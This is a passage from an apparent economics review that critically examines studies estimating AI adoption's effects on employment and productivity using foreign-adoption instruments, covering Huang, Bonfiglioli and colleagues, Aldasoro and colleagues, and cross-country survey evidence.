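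If both surveys make the same errors, C(e, v) is 0.5 and the instrumented estimate is also two-thirds of β. If they share half of the error, the estimate is 0.8β. Like common shocks, shared errors strengthen the first stage.

Several of the problems above are likely to affect both US and foreign surveys. If sector B uses AI lightly in both Germany and the United States, yes-or-no questions overstate its use in both. Firms everywhere may overlook AI that is built into ordinary software, or call ordinary software AI because customers like the word. A second survey of the same kind can't correct these errors, but a different kind of measure, such as hours of use or spending on AI, might.

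If a survey understates every sector's adoption rate by the same proportion, the estimated effect per point of adoption will be too large. Suppose AI lowered employment by 1 percent in a country where 34 percent of firms used it, but the survey question was so narrow that only 7 percent said yes. The true effect is about 0.03 percent per point of adoption, but the estimate would be about 0.14 percent. The instrument does not correct this, because the error is in the scale of domestic adoption. An estimated effect "per point of AI adoption" therefore means little without the wording of the question, and a BTOS series that runs across November 2025 combines two scales.

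### Why some European industries adopt more than others

Cette and colleagues studied which factors are associated with higher AI adoption in 24 industries across 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. They compared each industry with the same industry in other countries, after controlling for overall differences between countries and years. The table shows the change in the share of firms using at least three AI technologies, in standard deviations, when a factor rises by one standard deviation. Standard errors are in brackets.

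| Driver | Change in adoption |
|---|---|
| Obstacles that firms report | −0.135 (0.029) |
| Organisational capital (mostly investment in management) | 0.180 (0.040) |
| ICT training and specialists | 0.195 (0.063) |
| Anticompetitive regulation of suppliers | −0.083 (0.049) |
| Strict hiring and firing rules, in industries with high staff turnover | −0.541 (0.170) |
| Share of workers aged 25 to 49 | 0.095 (0.040) |

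Firms in the same industry with access to the same tools adopt AI to different degrees, depending on their managers, their staff and the law. Most of these conditions can also affect employment directly. Strict firing rules slow both AI adoption and layoffs, and well-managed firms may grow faster with or without AI.

The reasons firms give for not adopting AI have also changed. In the averages for 2021 to 2024, legal, ethical and privacy worries were associated with lower adoption (−0.160), as was cost (−0.111). In 2025 neither mattered, but a poor fit between AI and the firm's data, skills or systems did (−0.271). Cette and colleagues acknowledge that cause and effect are uncertain, because firms may discover that they lack skills only once they start using AI. To try to address this, they used the obstacles reported in other countries as an instrument, and the results held. This instrument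 relies on the same idea as foreign exposure, and it fails in the same way if firms in several countries face the same obstacle for the same reason.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that a shortage of middle-aged workers pushed European factories to adopt robots. AI adoption, by contrast, is higher where workers aged 25 to 49 are more common, and there is weaker evidence that it is lower where more workers are over 50. Ageing therefore can't serve as an outside reason for Europe's AI adoption the way it did for robots.

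Cette and colleagues compare each industry with itself across countries, which sets aside whatever makes software firms adopt more than builders everywhere. This limits the evidence their study provides about a foreign-exposure instrument, which relies on that common pattern. Their results show that adoption responds to business conditions, but not which conditions explain the ranking of sectors that Europe and America share.

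According to the U.S. Census Bureau, American firms that adopted robots most often said they wanted to automate tasks done by people (50.8 percent) or to improve quality, while those that adopted AI most often said they wanted to make processes better or more reliable (45.8 percent). Information about competitors can also affect firms' plans. In a randomised trial that Ferrando and colleagues describe, researchers told some euro area firms how much their domestic competitors had invested in AI. Most had underestimated the amount, and the firms given this information raised AI's share of their planned investment by nearly 2 percentage points.

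## European AI adoption as an instrument for American regions

*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang 2024), by an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses European AI adoption as an instrument to estimate how AI affected employment in the 722 American commuting zones between 2010 and 2021. It follows the robot design almost exactly, but replaces robot counts with survey adoption rates. A revision under the same title (Huang 2025) adds wages and a model of the national economy. The estimated losses are large, but several features of the design make them hard to trust.

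### How Huang measured exposure

For American adoption, Huang used the 2021 data from the Annual Business Survey, which give the share of firms in each of 47 industries that use machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles. Huang averaged the five rates. Data processing and hosting came first, at 6 percent. For European adoption, Huang used the share of EU firms in each of 27 industries that use at least one AI technology on Eurostat's 2021 list. The two measures of a zone's exposure are then

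US exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (shareᵢⱼ,₂₀₁₀ × US adoptionⱼ,₂₀₂₁)

EU exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (shareᵢⱼ,₁₉₉₀ × EU adoptionⱼ,₂₀₂₁)

The second is the instrument for the first. Huang used 1990 shares for the instrument because information technology spread quickly from the mid-1990s, and zones that adopted it early would probably also adopt AI early. Shares from 1980 might have been too old to predict a zone's industries in 2010.

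Neither survey has figures for 2010, so Huang assumed that no firm used AI that year and treated the 2021 rate as the growth since then. AI had made little progress on research benchmarks by 2010, but voice recognition software and guided vehicles had been on the market for years. The assumption also means that the design measures adoption at only one point in time. Huang therefore can't compare two periods and allow each zone its own trend, as Acemoglu and Restrepo could with the 1990s and 2000s. As a result, the shifts include any lasting difference between computer-heavy industries and the rest, along with AI adoption.

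The case for using Europe is also weaker for AI than it was for robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo picked countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots. Huang picked the EU because data from other large adopters, such as China, are hard to get and because Europe ranks highly in an IMF index of readiness for AI. If events in Silicon Valley drive AI adoption worldwide, European adoption partly reflects American conditions.

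The European list omits finance, health care and education, which are on the American list, so the instrument in effect gives these industries a shift of zero. Suppose European adoption were 8 percent in every industry on the European list. A zone with 90 percent of its workers in those industries would get an exposure of 7.2, and a zone with 60 percent, because it has many hospitals and banks, would get 4.8. The gap of 2.4 would reflect only the share of each zone's employment that the list covers, not AI adoption. Controlling for that share would remove the gap, but Huang does not do so.

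### The estimates

Huang's regressions control for each zone's population, demographics, manufacturing, routine jobs, offshorable jobs, and exposure to robots and Chinese imports. The table gives the effect of a one-percentage-point increase in American exposure on the employment rate of people aged 16 to 65, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Shares from 1990 | Shares from 1995 | Average of 1990–95 |
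|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2021 | −7.5 (3.1) | −5.7 (3.0) | −8.4 (3.1) |
| 2010–2021, without the most exposed 1% of zones | −9.0 (4.2) | −6.3 (3.9) | −10.1 (4.2) |
| 2010–2019 | −7.1 (3.1) | −6.5 (2.9) | −8.2 (3.1) |
| 1980–2010 (before AI) | 2.2 (4.7) | −1.2 (5.4) | 0.7 (5.1) |
| First-stage F, all zones | 58.2 | 52.8 | 57.3 |

The first stage is strong, but as in the robot study, it relates one prediction to another and does not show that firms in exposed zones used more AI.

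Exposure varies little across zones, so a difference of a full percentage point is far outside the usual range. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, about 0.13 points, lowers the employment rate by 0.98 points and annual wages by 2.3 percent. The wage result is weaker because the estimate for annual wages is significant only at the 10 percent level, the one for hourly wages is not significant, and the paper gives the period as 2010 to 2018 in one place and 2010 to 2021 in another.

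The employment estimate is also significant only at the 10 percent level with shares from 1995, and it is not significant without the most exposed zones. Huang dropped those zones to address the concern about Silicon Valley, and each estimate became larger but less precise. Ending the sample period in 2019 changes little, so the pandemic's effect on employment does not explain the result. But the adoption figures date from 2021, and the pandemic may have changed which industries had adopted AI by then.

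Huang reports no OLS estimates for comparison, so a reader cannot see how much the European instrument changed the answer.

### Is an effect this large plausible?

Huang puts the gap in employment between a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th at 1.25 points, which implies an exposure gap of 1.25 / 7.5 = 0.17 percentage points. Exposure is an average over five technologies, so the share of firms using AI is at most 5 × 0.17 = 0.83 percentage points higher in the more exposed zone. In a separate regression, Huang estimates that one point of exposure lowers the number of jobs by about 11 percent, which implies that the more exposed zone lost 0.17 × 11 = 1.8 percent of its jobs.

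In the Census Bureau's figures for late 2025, firms using AI employed nearly twice as many people as the average firm. If that was also true in 2021, the extra adopters employed about 1.5 percent of the zone's workers. Even if they had all closed, that would not explain the whole loss. Job losses can spread to other businesses, but if they spread as much as in the robot study, where manufacturing accounted for about a third of the loss, the adopters would still have had to cut more than 40 percent of their staff.

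Such a number could arise because firms in exposed zones use far more AI than their industries' national adoption rates imply. In that case the estimate per point of exposure is too large, but AI did cause the job losses. The exposed zones may instead have lost jobs for other reasons. We can't tell which from the arithmetic alone, but I doubt the first explanation accounts for most of the gap, given how little AI could do before 2021.

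The pattern of losses also fits older technologies better than AI. Huang finds the largest losses among people who finished high school but not college, in manufacturing and in low-skill services, a category that includes retail, transport and, oddly, the information industry. College graduates lost almost nothing. Huang notes that this resembles earlier waves of automation and that AI may help highly skilled workers instead of replacing them. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the instrument picked up the long decline of routine work.

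### The test on earlier decades

Huang regressed changes in employment between 1980 and 2010 on later exposure to AI and found no significant relationship, but the confidence intervals are wide. With shares from 1990, the 95 percent interval runs from −7.1 to 11.5 and narrowly excludes the main estimate of −7.5. With shares from 1995, it runs from −11.8 to 9.4 and includes the corresponding estimate of −5.7.

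These numbers understate the test's evidence against a steady trend, because the earlier period is almost three times as long. A decline of 7.1 points over 30 years is equivalent to 2.6 points over 11 years, about a third of the main estimate. With shares from 1995, the same calculation gives 4.3 points, or three-quarters of the estimate.

The test is much less able to detect a decline that began late. If employment in exposed zones held steady until 2000 and then fell 7 points per point of exposure by 2010, the 30-year result would still fall within the interval. A decline that continued at that pace would produce the entire effect that Huang attributes to AI. A separate test for 2000 to 2010 would be more useful, since computers and the internet were already changing work in the same zones.

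Starting in 2010 causes another problem, because American employment was then near its low point and the places that the recession had hit hardest had the most jobs to regain. If computing centres had lost fewer jobs, their recovery would have been weaker, which could show up in the regression as harm from AI. Partly for this reason, Huang tried measuring American exposure with local industry shares from 2005 and got −7.1, but that test still measures employment growth from 2010.

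### Missing industry weights and standard errors

Huang's 2024 version cites the econometric work on shift-share designs, but that work's conclusions and methods do not affect the results in the 2025 version, which clusters standard errors by state and reports no Rotemberg weights.

Huang's main estimate is only 2.4 times its standard error, so a standard error 25 percent larger would make it insignificant at the 5 percent level. Correcting for similar industry mixes across places widened the China study's confidence intervals by up to 66 percent. The same widening would give Huang's estimate an interval from about −17.5 to 2.5. The correction may be smaller here, as it was in the robot study, but there is no reason to assume so with at most 27 European shifts, some of them for very large industries such as retail.

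Without the weights, a reader cannot tell which industries produce the result. Computer programming and data processing could dominate it, as car-making dominated the robot study. If so, the regression mostly compares technology centres with everywhere else, and anything else that happened to technology centres after 2010 could explain the result. Dropping the most exposed 1 percent of zones removes eight zones but leaves the industry's influence on the other 714.

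### From a local loss to a national range

Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Huang used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy from differences between zones. In the model, AI can do a share θ of tasks and does each for a fraction Δ less than a worker would cost. Adopting AI has a fixed cost and multiplies a firm's unit cost by 1 − θΔ. Only the most productive firms sell enough to recover the fixed cost. As AI improves, θ rises and more firms adopt, which causes the same displacement and productivity effects as in the robot model.

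Huang set Δ at 0.27, roughly the average time saving in two experiments with generative AI, one on writing and one on customer service. Huang then chose θ = 0.065 so that the model reproduces the local employment estimate of −7.5, and set people's willingness to work partly to match the wage estimate. These values imply that adopting AI lowers a firm's unit cost by 0.065 × 0.27 = 1.8 percent.

In the regressions, one more adopting firm per thousand lowers a zone's employment rate by 0.75 points relative to other zones. In the model, the same increase nationwide raises the employment rate by 0.14 points and wages by 0.99 percent. Huang considers the assumed cost saving of 0.27 optimistic, particularly for the older kinds of AI that the data cover. For savings below 30 percent, the employment effect ranges from −0.20 to +0.15 points and the wage effect from −0.8 to +1.0 percent, with worse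 results for smaller savings. The sign of the national effect therefore comes from an assumption about costs, not from the regional data. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model gave a national loss with a saving of 30 percent, so even a similar assumption does not guarantee the same sign.

The size of the effects is also doubtful. The model predicts that one more adopter per thousand firms raises national output by 5.45 percent. At that rate, one more percentage point of adoption would raise output by more than half, yet 2.8 percent of American firms already used machine learning in the 2018 survey round.

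The cause is probably a linear approximation that Huang uses far outside its range. The model starts with one adopter per 100,000 firms, so adding one per thousand multiplies adoption by about 100. In the model, the share of firms that adopt is

π = z*^(−φ), with φ = 10.13

where z* is the productivity a firm needs for AI to be worth the fixed cost. When π rises from 0.00001 to 0.00101, the logarithm of z* falls by ln(101) / 10.13 = 0.46. The linear version gives 0.001 / (10.13 × 0.00001) = 9.9, more than 20 times as much.

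The calibration also treats −7.5, the estimate for the employment rate in percentage points, as a percentage change in the number of jobs, for which Huang's own estimate is −11. For these reasons, the range from −0.20 to +0.15 is weak evidence about the national effect.

### American shifts in 188 industries

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied the same 722 zones without foreign data. They measured AI adoption by counting workers who might build or run AI systems. They started with 54 software tools, such as Python and Apache Spark, and used a government database of job requirements to find occupations whose vacancies often ask for at least two of them. Removing occupations that don't draw on degrees in computing, mathematics or operations research left 19 "AI-related" occupations. A zone's adoption is the growth in the number of these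 jobs over a decade, divided by its total employment in 2000.

The instrument multiplies each industry's share of local employment in 1980 by the national growth in its AI-related jobs, relative to the industry's size in 2000. It covers 188 industries and two decades, 2000 to 2010 and 2010 to 2020.

| | Huang | Bonfiglioli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | EU firms using AI, 2021 | Growth in AI-related jobs in US industries |
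| Industries in the instrument | 27 | 188 |
| Local adoption | Predicted from industry mix | Counted from census and survey data |
| Period | 2010–2021 | 2000–2010 and 2010–2020 |
| First-stage F | 58.2 | 28.0 |
| Effect of one standard deviation on the employment rate | −0.98 points | −1.0 points |

Their preferred estimate is −1.59 (0.38), compared with −0.24 (0.10) from OLS. It implies that the employment rate in the average zone would have grown by 0.6 points more per decade without AI. *Economic Policy*'s summary of the study, *AI adoption and jobs*, gives the same figure. Bonfiglioli and colleagues explain the gap between the two estimates by local booms, which lead firms to hire and adopt AI at the same time. The abstract of the published article, *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2025), also reports robust negative effects.

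Bonfiglioli and colleagues had detailed domestic data, so they could run better checks than Huang. With two decades, they could allow each zone its own trend, which gave −1.30 (0.44). Standard errors based on the method of Borusyak and colleagues were close to the usual ones. Bonfiglioli and colleagues' test on 1980 to 2000 gave 0.25 (0.17), with an interval from about −0.08 to 0.59, so earlier declines close to the later size are very unlikely. They don't report Rotemberg weights either, but when they dropped the 10% of industries with the largest shifts, including most that produce AI, they got −1.95 (0.66).

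They give up protection against American shocks. If American software companies boom, they hire programmers everywhere, and the instrument rises in every zone that has such companies. Bonfiglioli and colleagues recalculated the shifts for each zone without its own workers and got an estimate of −2.22 (1.13). This removes each zone's influence on the national figures, but not a shock that hits the industry across the country.

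The shift also rises when an industry grows without changing its mix of occupations. An industry that doubles in size this way has twice as many programmers, so it counts as adopting AI. Adjusting for industry growth gave an estimate of −3.44 (1.47), but the first-stage F-statistic fell to 7.9, below the usual minimum of 10.

Their first-stage coefficient is 9.6, but it would be about 1, as it was for robots, if AI-related jobs in a zone grew in line with its industries. The 2024 draft puts these occupations at about 0.14 percent of national employment in the 2000s and just over 0.2 percent in 2020, yet the average zone gained AI-related jobs worth 0.38 percent of its employment per decade. These figures are hard to reconcile. Unless the shifts and the local counts use different scales by mistake, AI-related jobs must have clustered in certain places far more than their industries can explain.

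### Places already rich in computing

The two studies find effects in the same direction and of almost exactly the same size per standard deviation. But they probably share a weakness, because anything else that slowed employment growth in computing centres would bias both estimates in the same direction. San Francisco, Seattle, Boston, New York and Washington rank high on exposure in Huang's maps, and the same West Coast states and eastern cities stand out in the maps of Bonfiglioli and colleagues. Using industry shares from 1980 or 1990 does not prevent this bias, because many of these places already specialised in computing by then.

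Huang objects that the job-based measure counts workers who tend to produce AI, often far from the firms that use it. The measure's 19 occupations include web developers, network administrators and computer support staff, most of whom had nothing to do with AI in 2005. Bonfiglioli and colleagues also counted only data scientists and again found that a one-standard-deviation increase lowers the employment rate by about 1 percentage point, which they see as confirmation. But data scientists made up about 0.01 percent of American workers in 2020, and the estimate implies that one more data scientist per thousand workers goes with 17 fewer jobs per thousand residents. Such a small group is more likely to reflect what kind of place a zone is than to have caused its job losses.

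Some evidence counts against this explanation. Bonfiglioli and colleagues controlled for growth in software, computers and communication equipment in each zone's industries, and the estimate stayed between −1.57 and −1.74. When they excluded the tenth of zones that had adopted most, the estimate was −2.54 (1.27). Huang, who uses the European design, does not control for information technology.

The studies disagree about who lost work. Huang finds significant losses among people under 26 and over 45, and none among those aged 26 to 35. Bonfiglioli and colleagues find that people aged 25 to 44 account for 88 percent of the loss and that people over 44 account for none. Part of the difference comes from how the studies measure employment. Huang divides the number of employed people in each age group by the size of that group. Bonfiglioli and colleagues divide it by the whole population, so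 young adults can appear to lose jobs when their share of a zone's population falls. Still, if both instruments isolated the same technology, one would expect the losses to fall on more similar age groups.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues checked that the pandemic did not drive their result by using data only up to 2019, which gave −1.61 (0.46). Neither study covers chatbots, because both study periods ended before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Huang's five technologies include guided vehicles and machine vision, so the estimate would be a poor guide to the effect of chatbots even if the study's design were sound.

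## American AI adoption as an instrument for European firms

Huang used European industries to predict AI adoption in American regions. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank instead used American firms' AI adoption to estimate the effects of AI on European firms. They concluded that AI raises a firm's labour productivity by 4 percent on average and has so far not reduced its workforce.

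### An industry trait from a benchmark country

Their design borrows from *Financial Dependence and Growth* (Rajan and Zingales, 1996), which studies whether well-developed financial markets help economies grow. If they do, industries that need a lot of outside money should grow relatively faster in countries where firms can raise it easily. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how much money a Korean industry would like to raise, and the amount it does raise also depends on Korean banks.

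Rajan and Zingales therefore measured the need among large listed American firms, which can raise money about as easily as any, and used the American figure for every country. They assumed that differences between industries carry over. If a drug company in the United States waits longer than a textile firm for an investment to pay off, the same should be true in Korea. With j for the industry and k for the country, their regression was

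growthⱼₖ = β × (American need for financeⱼ × financial developmentₖ) + industry effectⱼ + country effectₖ

The American figure is a proxy for a trait that economists can't measure in other countries, not an instrument. β measures how the effect of that trait varies with each country's financial markets. Rajan and Zingales found the pattern they expected in data from the 1980s.

A later criticism that also matters for AI is that American industries may raise a lot of money because demand for their products is growing worldwide, and the same industries in other countries with good financial markets would respond to that demand. Fisman and Love (2003), in *Financial Dependence and Growth Revisited*, tested this by adding each industry's American sales growth, also multiplied by financial development. The need for finance was then no longer statistically significant, but sales growth was. The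 industry effect can't remove this common demand shock, because the shock affects some countries more than others.

The other criticism is that American figures describe some countries better than others. Ciccone and Papaioannou (2022), in *Estimating Cross-Industry Cross-Country Interaction Models Using Benchmark Industry Characteristics*, showed that the resulting errors push β towards zero if they are unrelated to other features of a country. But if countries that use American technology also tend to have American-style institutions, the estimate can be too large or entirely spurious.

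Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues applied the benchmark idea to AI in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025). Aldasoro and colleagues describe this earlier strategy as using American adoption rates by sector, but the published paper uses exposure scores, which reflect how much AI could help with the abilities required by an industry's occupations in the United States. Gambacorta and colleagues multiplied each score by the IMF's index of how ready a country is for AI, and related the result to growth in real value added between 2022 and 2023 for 16 industries in 56 economies.

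The coefficient was 3.04 (standard error 1.39). When a country's readiness is one standard deviation higher, the growth gap between industries at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure is about 2 percentage points wider. Controlling for robots hardly changed the result.

Both criticisms apply. American scores probably describe banks in Denmark (readiness 0.78) better than banks in Nepal (0.35). Anything else that favoured finance and information over farming and construction in rich countries in 2023 would also look like an effect of AI. Two points is a lot for a single year that began weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and Gambacorta and colleagues report no test on earlier years. They measure value added and do not estimate an effect on employment.

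### What the EIB asks firms

Aldasoro and colleagues used the EIB's annual survey, which covers about 12,000 non-financial firms in all 27 EU countries and, since 2019, 800 in the United States. They pooled the responses from 2019 to 2024 and linked them to company accounts.

Firms in the survey can answer that they do not use big data analytics and AI, use them in parts of the business, or have organised the entire business around them. Aldasoro and colleagues count the last two answers as adoption. The survey's definition includes machine learning, process automation and "algorithms", so a firm that only runs an old forecasting program may count as an adopter. The survey first included a separate question on generative AI in 2025, when 37 percent of EU firms and 36 percent of American firms reported using it (EIB, 2025).

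Asking firms on both continents the same question improves on Huang's two surveys, although any error caused by the wording will then affect both sets of answers. Overall adoption rates can also be similar even when adoption within a sector, or how widely firms use AI, differs greatly. In the 2025 round, 48 percent of EU manufacturers used big data or AI, compared with 28 percent of American ones. Among firms that used AI, 81 percent in the United States but only 55 percent in the EU used it in at least two internal processes.

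### Five American counterparts for each European firm

Aldasoro and colleagues first grouped firms by sector and size. Within each group they compared firms on four traits:

- investment per employee
- whether the firm had issued bonds or shares
- whether it had introduced new products, services or processes
- whether it had a formal system for monitoring its performance against targets

They chose these traits because adopters and non-adopters differed most on them. For example, 71 percent of adopters had a monitoring system, compared with 46 percent of non-adopters.

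They then combined the four traits into a propensity score, which is normally the probability that a firm with given traits belongs to one group rather than another (here, European rather than American). They matched each European firm with the five American firms whose scores were closest. The study's instrument equals 1 for a European firm if at least three of its five matches used AI, and 0 otherwise.

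The majority rule exaggerates differences in adoption. If 28 percent of American manufacturers use AI and a European manufacturer draws five of them at random, the chance that at least three use it is about 14 percent. Most European manufacturers would then count as non-users, whether or not they use AI.

### Higher productivity, no clear change in employment

The regressions compare firms in the same country, sector and year, and allow for differences between size and age groups. They also control for the previous year's growth in fixed assets, profitability, debt and total assets. The table gives the approximate percentage difference between firms with and without AI, with standard errors in brackets.

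| Outcome | Actual adoption | American-based value |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover per employee, without the controls | 16.2 (1.1) | 15.6 (3.0) |
| Turnover per employee | 2.8 (1.1) | 4.1 (1.9) |
| Employment | 7.9 (0.6) | −1.2 (1.0) |
| Total wage bill | 13.5 (1.0) | 2.4 (1.4) |
| Pay per employee | 6.9 (0.8) | 3.3 (1.1) |

Aldasoro and colleagues interpret the rise from 2.8 to 4.1 as a sign that the firms' own choices had hidden part of AI's benefit. But the 1.3-point difference is smaller than the standard error of the second estimate. They also mark the 4.1 as significant at the 1 percent level, although an estimate 2.2 times its standard error is significant only at the 5 percent level. Their bootstrap repeats the matching 500 times with resampled American firms but keeps the European sample fixed, so it leaves out part of the uncertainty.

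Turnover per employee is a rough measure of productivity because a firm can raise its turnover by buying in more parts or services, without its workers producing more. The estimate for value added per employee, which excludes bought-in inputs, is 3.4 percent (1.8), significant only at the 10 percent level.

The gains were concentrated in larger firms. Turnover per employee was 7.9 percent higher (2.4) in firms with at least 250 employees and 4.0 percent higher (2.4) in those with 50 to 249. The estimates for smaller firms were negative and not significant.

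Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the combination of higher productivity and unchanged employment to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker. But they don't estimate AI's effect on capital per worker, and output per worker could also rise because firms use the same equipment better.

### The missing first stage

Aldasoro and colleagues put the American-based value directly into the regression in place of actual adoption, instead of using two-stage least squares. The 4.1 percent is therefore a reduced-form estimate of the effect of having American counterparts that mostly use AI. To get the effect of using AI, they would have to divide it by the first-stage estimate, which they do not report.

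Both variables are yes-or-no, so the first stage is the difference in the share of firms using AI between European firms with an instrument value of 1 and those with a value of 0. The two estimates would be the same only if the American-based instrument correctly predicted whether each firm used AI.

Their other results allow a rough guess at the first stage. After controlling for sector, size and age, European firms with a monitoring system were 11.1 percentage points more likely to use AI, and innovating firms were 5.8 points more likely. In the United States, the figures were 12.4 and 5.0. In both places, firms with both traits were therefore about 17 points more likely to use AI than firms with neither.

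Suppose that half of the European firms in a sector have both traits and half have neither. A quarter of the firms with neither use AI, and each European firm is matched to American firms with the same traits.

| | Neither trait | Both traits |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, in Europe and the United States | 25% | 42% |
| European firms given a value of 1 | 10% | 35% |

Of the European firms with a value of 1, 0.35 / 0.45 = 78 percent have both traits, compared with 0.65 / 1.55 = 42 percent of those with a value of 0. With this gap of 36 percentage points, firms with a value of 1 are only 0.36 × 17 = 6 points more likely to use AI. Dividing the 4.1 percent by a first stage of 0.06 would give 68 percent, which is too large to believe.

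The actual first stage could be stronger, because investment and bond or share issues also affect the matching, or weaker, because firms with similar propensity scores can have different traits. A weak first stage would matter most for the employment result. The 95 percent confidence interval for the −1.2 percent estimate runs from about −3.2 to 0.8. Even with a first stage of 0.25, four times the rough guess, the interval for the effect of using AI would run from about −13 to 3 percent. The results therefore don't rule out a substantial loss of jobs at firms that adopt AI.

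### Where the variation comes from

The robot instrument relied entirely on differences between industries abroad. Aldasoro and colleagues remove those differences by comparing firms only within the same country, sector and year. The advantage is that a shock affecting all German carmakers equally in a given year drops out of the estimate, even if it also hits American carmakers. But the estimate also can't use differences in AI adoption between American sectors, such as the higher use among software firms than among hotels.

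Little information from the American data is left. The size effects are the same in every sector, so the American-based value can still reflect sector differences in how far large firms lead small ones. Otherwise, two firms in the same country, sector and year have different values because their own traits led to different American counterparts, or because of chance in which American firms were closest.

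The four matching traits are a problem for the exclusion restriction because they can raise productivity without AI. Aldasoro and colleagues chose them partly because earlier research treats financial capacity, innovation and good management as "determinants of both AI adoption and productivity outcomes". The controls include none of the four traits, although one control, growth in fixed assets, is related to investment per employee.

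In the example, the direct effect of the traits would not have to be large to produce the whole 4.1 percent estimate. If firms with both traits were 11.4 percent more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, firms with a value of 1 would appear 0.36 × 11.4 = 4.1 percent more productive.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms with an American-based value of 1 were 7.8 percentage points more likely to have introduced something new to the firm, while actual adopters were 3.5 points more likely. They take this as further support for capital deepening. But innovation is one of the traits used to match European firms with American ones. A European firm that innovates tends to be matched with American firms that innovate, and those are more likely to use AI. The American-based value would therefore be higher for innovators even if AI had no effect on innovation.

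Controlling for the four traits would block this path but would also remove most of the connection between the American-based value and a European firm's actual adoption. Random variation in which American firm is matched can't restore that connection, because a German firm does not become more likely to use AI when the nearest American firm in a survey happens to use it.

### How well the checks answer these objections

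Aldasoro and colleagues argue that American firms operate outside the EU's influence, so their AI adoption is independent of European policies and of European firms' unobserved traits. Independence from European policies is plausible. But a European firm's own traits determine which American firms it is matched with, so the instrument's value for that firm depends on those traits.

Their main evidence for the design is that matching made the firms more alike. American firms invested 8.2 percent more per employee than European firms before matching and only 0.8 percent more afterwards, and the gaps in the other three traits also narrowed. Closer resemblance reduces bias in an ordinary matching study, which compares the outcomes of similar firms with and without a technology. Here the American firms contribute only their answer about AI, and the more closely they resemble the European firm,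 the more that answer depends on the European firm's own traits.

Aldasoro and colleagues also tried other sets of fixed effects, in case global shocks or industry trends affected both continents. With separate effects for each sector and year and for each country and year, the estimate was again 4.1 percent (1.1). Without any country effects, it rose to 7.6 percent (1.5), probably because it then also reflected differences between firms in rich and poor countries.

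The estimate was 3.3 percent (1.5) with country-year effects but no sector effects, which brings back the differences between industries. These results make a shared industry shock an unlikely explanation and suggest that differences between American industries contribute little to the estimate. Using three or seven American counterparts instead of five did not change the main results, but none of these checks addresses the direct effect of the traits.

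A test on earlier years would be more informative. The study compares levels of productivity and employment, so it does not distinguish firms that were already productive before they used AI from firms that became productive afterwards. The EIB has surveyed firms since 2016, three years before it first asked about AI. For firms that took part in both periods, economists could check whether those with a higher American-based value were already more productive in 2016. Some would have used AI by then, but a gap of about 4 percent that early would suggest that the traits explain the difference.

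## What happens when AI reaches the same sectors in every country at once

Industrial robots spread over decades, so Acemoglu and Restrepo could choose five European countries that were ahead of the United States. Economists studying chatbots had no such group of countries, because people in most countries could use ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, American adults took up general-purpose AI faster than they had taken up the personal computer or the internet.

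When AI reaches the same sectors in every country at once, economists can no longer use timing to separate its effects from those of other events that hit those sectors in the same years. The simultaneous start does not by itself bias a foreign-exposure estimate, because the design needs a cause that raises adoption both at home and abroad, such as a better language model.

### The same products, used unequally

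Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries, with about 5,000 responses per country in mid-2025 and 3,000 in early 2026. The available products were nearly identical. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and the basic version is free in all seven countries. Yet in 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, compared with 32 percent of European workers, ranging from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in Britain. Americans spent 5.2 percent of all working hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

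Firms' adoption of AI took off at about the same time across the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes many EU members. In the EU, the share of firms using AI stayed at about 8 percent until 2023 and then reached 20 percent within two years. The OECD (2026) reports almost the same path for its members: 8.7 percent in 2023, 14.2 percent in 2024 and 20.2 percent in 2025.

Bick and colleagues calculated how much smaller the gap in AI use between American and European workers would be if Europe had the American mix of workers and firms. The gap averaged 10.9 percentage points over the two surveys, and the mix accounted for 6.1 of them. Two-thirds of that part came from occupation, industry and firm size, and the rest from age, education and sex. When they also included whether employers encouraged AI use, they could account for more than 95 percent of the gap in five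 of the six countries. Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47 percent used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10 percent if not.

These are associations, and some employers may encourage AI because their staff already use it. In any case, a gap in adoption between countries does little harm to a foreign-exposure instrument, which depends on whether the same sectors lead in each country. If every European sector used AI at three-quarters of the American rate, the first-stage coefficient would be 4/3, and dividing the reduced-form estimate by it would correct for the gap.

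### How closely the sector rankings agree

The ranking of sectors by AI use is very similar across countries at the top and bottom. In all seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, more workers used AI in information and communication than in hotels and food. Three surveys of different populations give a similar order.

| | What it measures | Leading sectors | Trailing sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
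| Bick and colleagues | Workers using generative AI, seven countries, 2025–26 | Information and communication: over 48% in every country | Hotels and food: under 33% in every country |
| Cette and colleagues | Firms using at least three AI technologies, 17 EU countries, 2025 | IT services, publishing and telecoms: over 20% | Construction, hotels and food: 5% or less |
| U.S. Census Bureau | American firms using AI, May 2026 | Information: 39.7%; finance: 33.9% | Retail: about 14% |

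AI adoption in Germany is above the EU average in all eight groups of industries compared in *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026). The gap is largest in information and communication, the group with the highest adoption (75.4 against 62.5 percent). Sector mix can also explain differences between countries. LISER's *AI adoption by firms in Luxembourg* (2026) used more than 3 million firm websites in four countries to measure adoption up to 2024. Luxembourg led with 23 percent of firms, but adjusting for its large financial sector lowered this to 14.3 percent, close to Germany's 14.8 percent.

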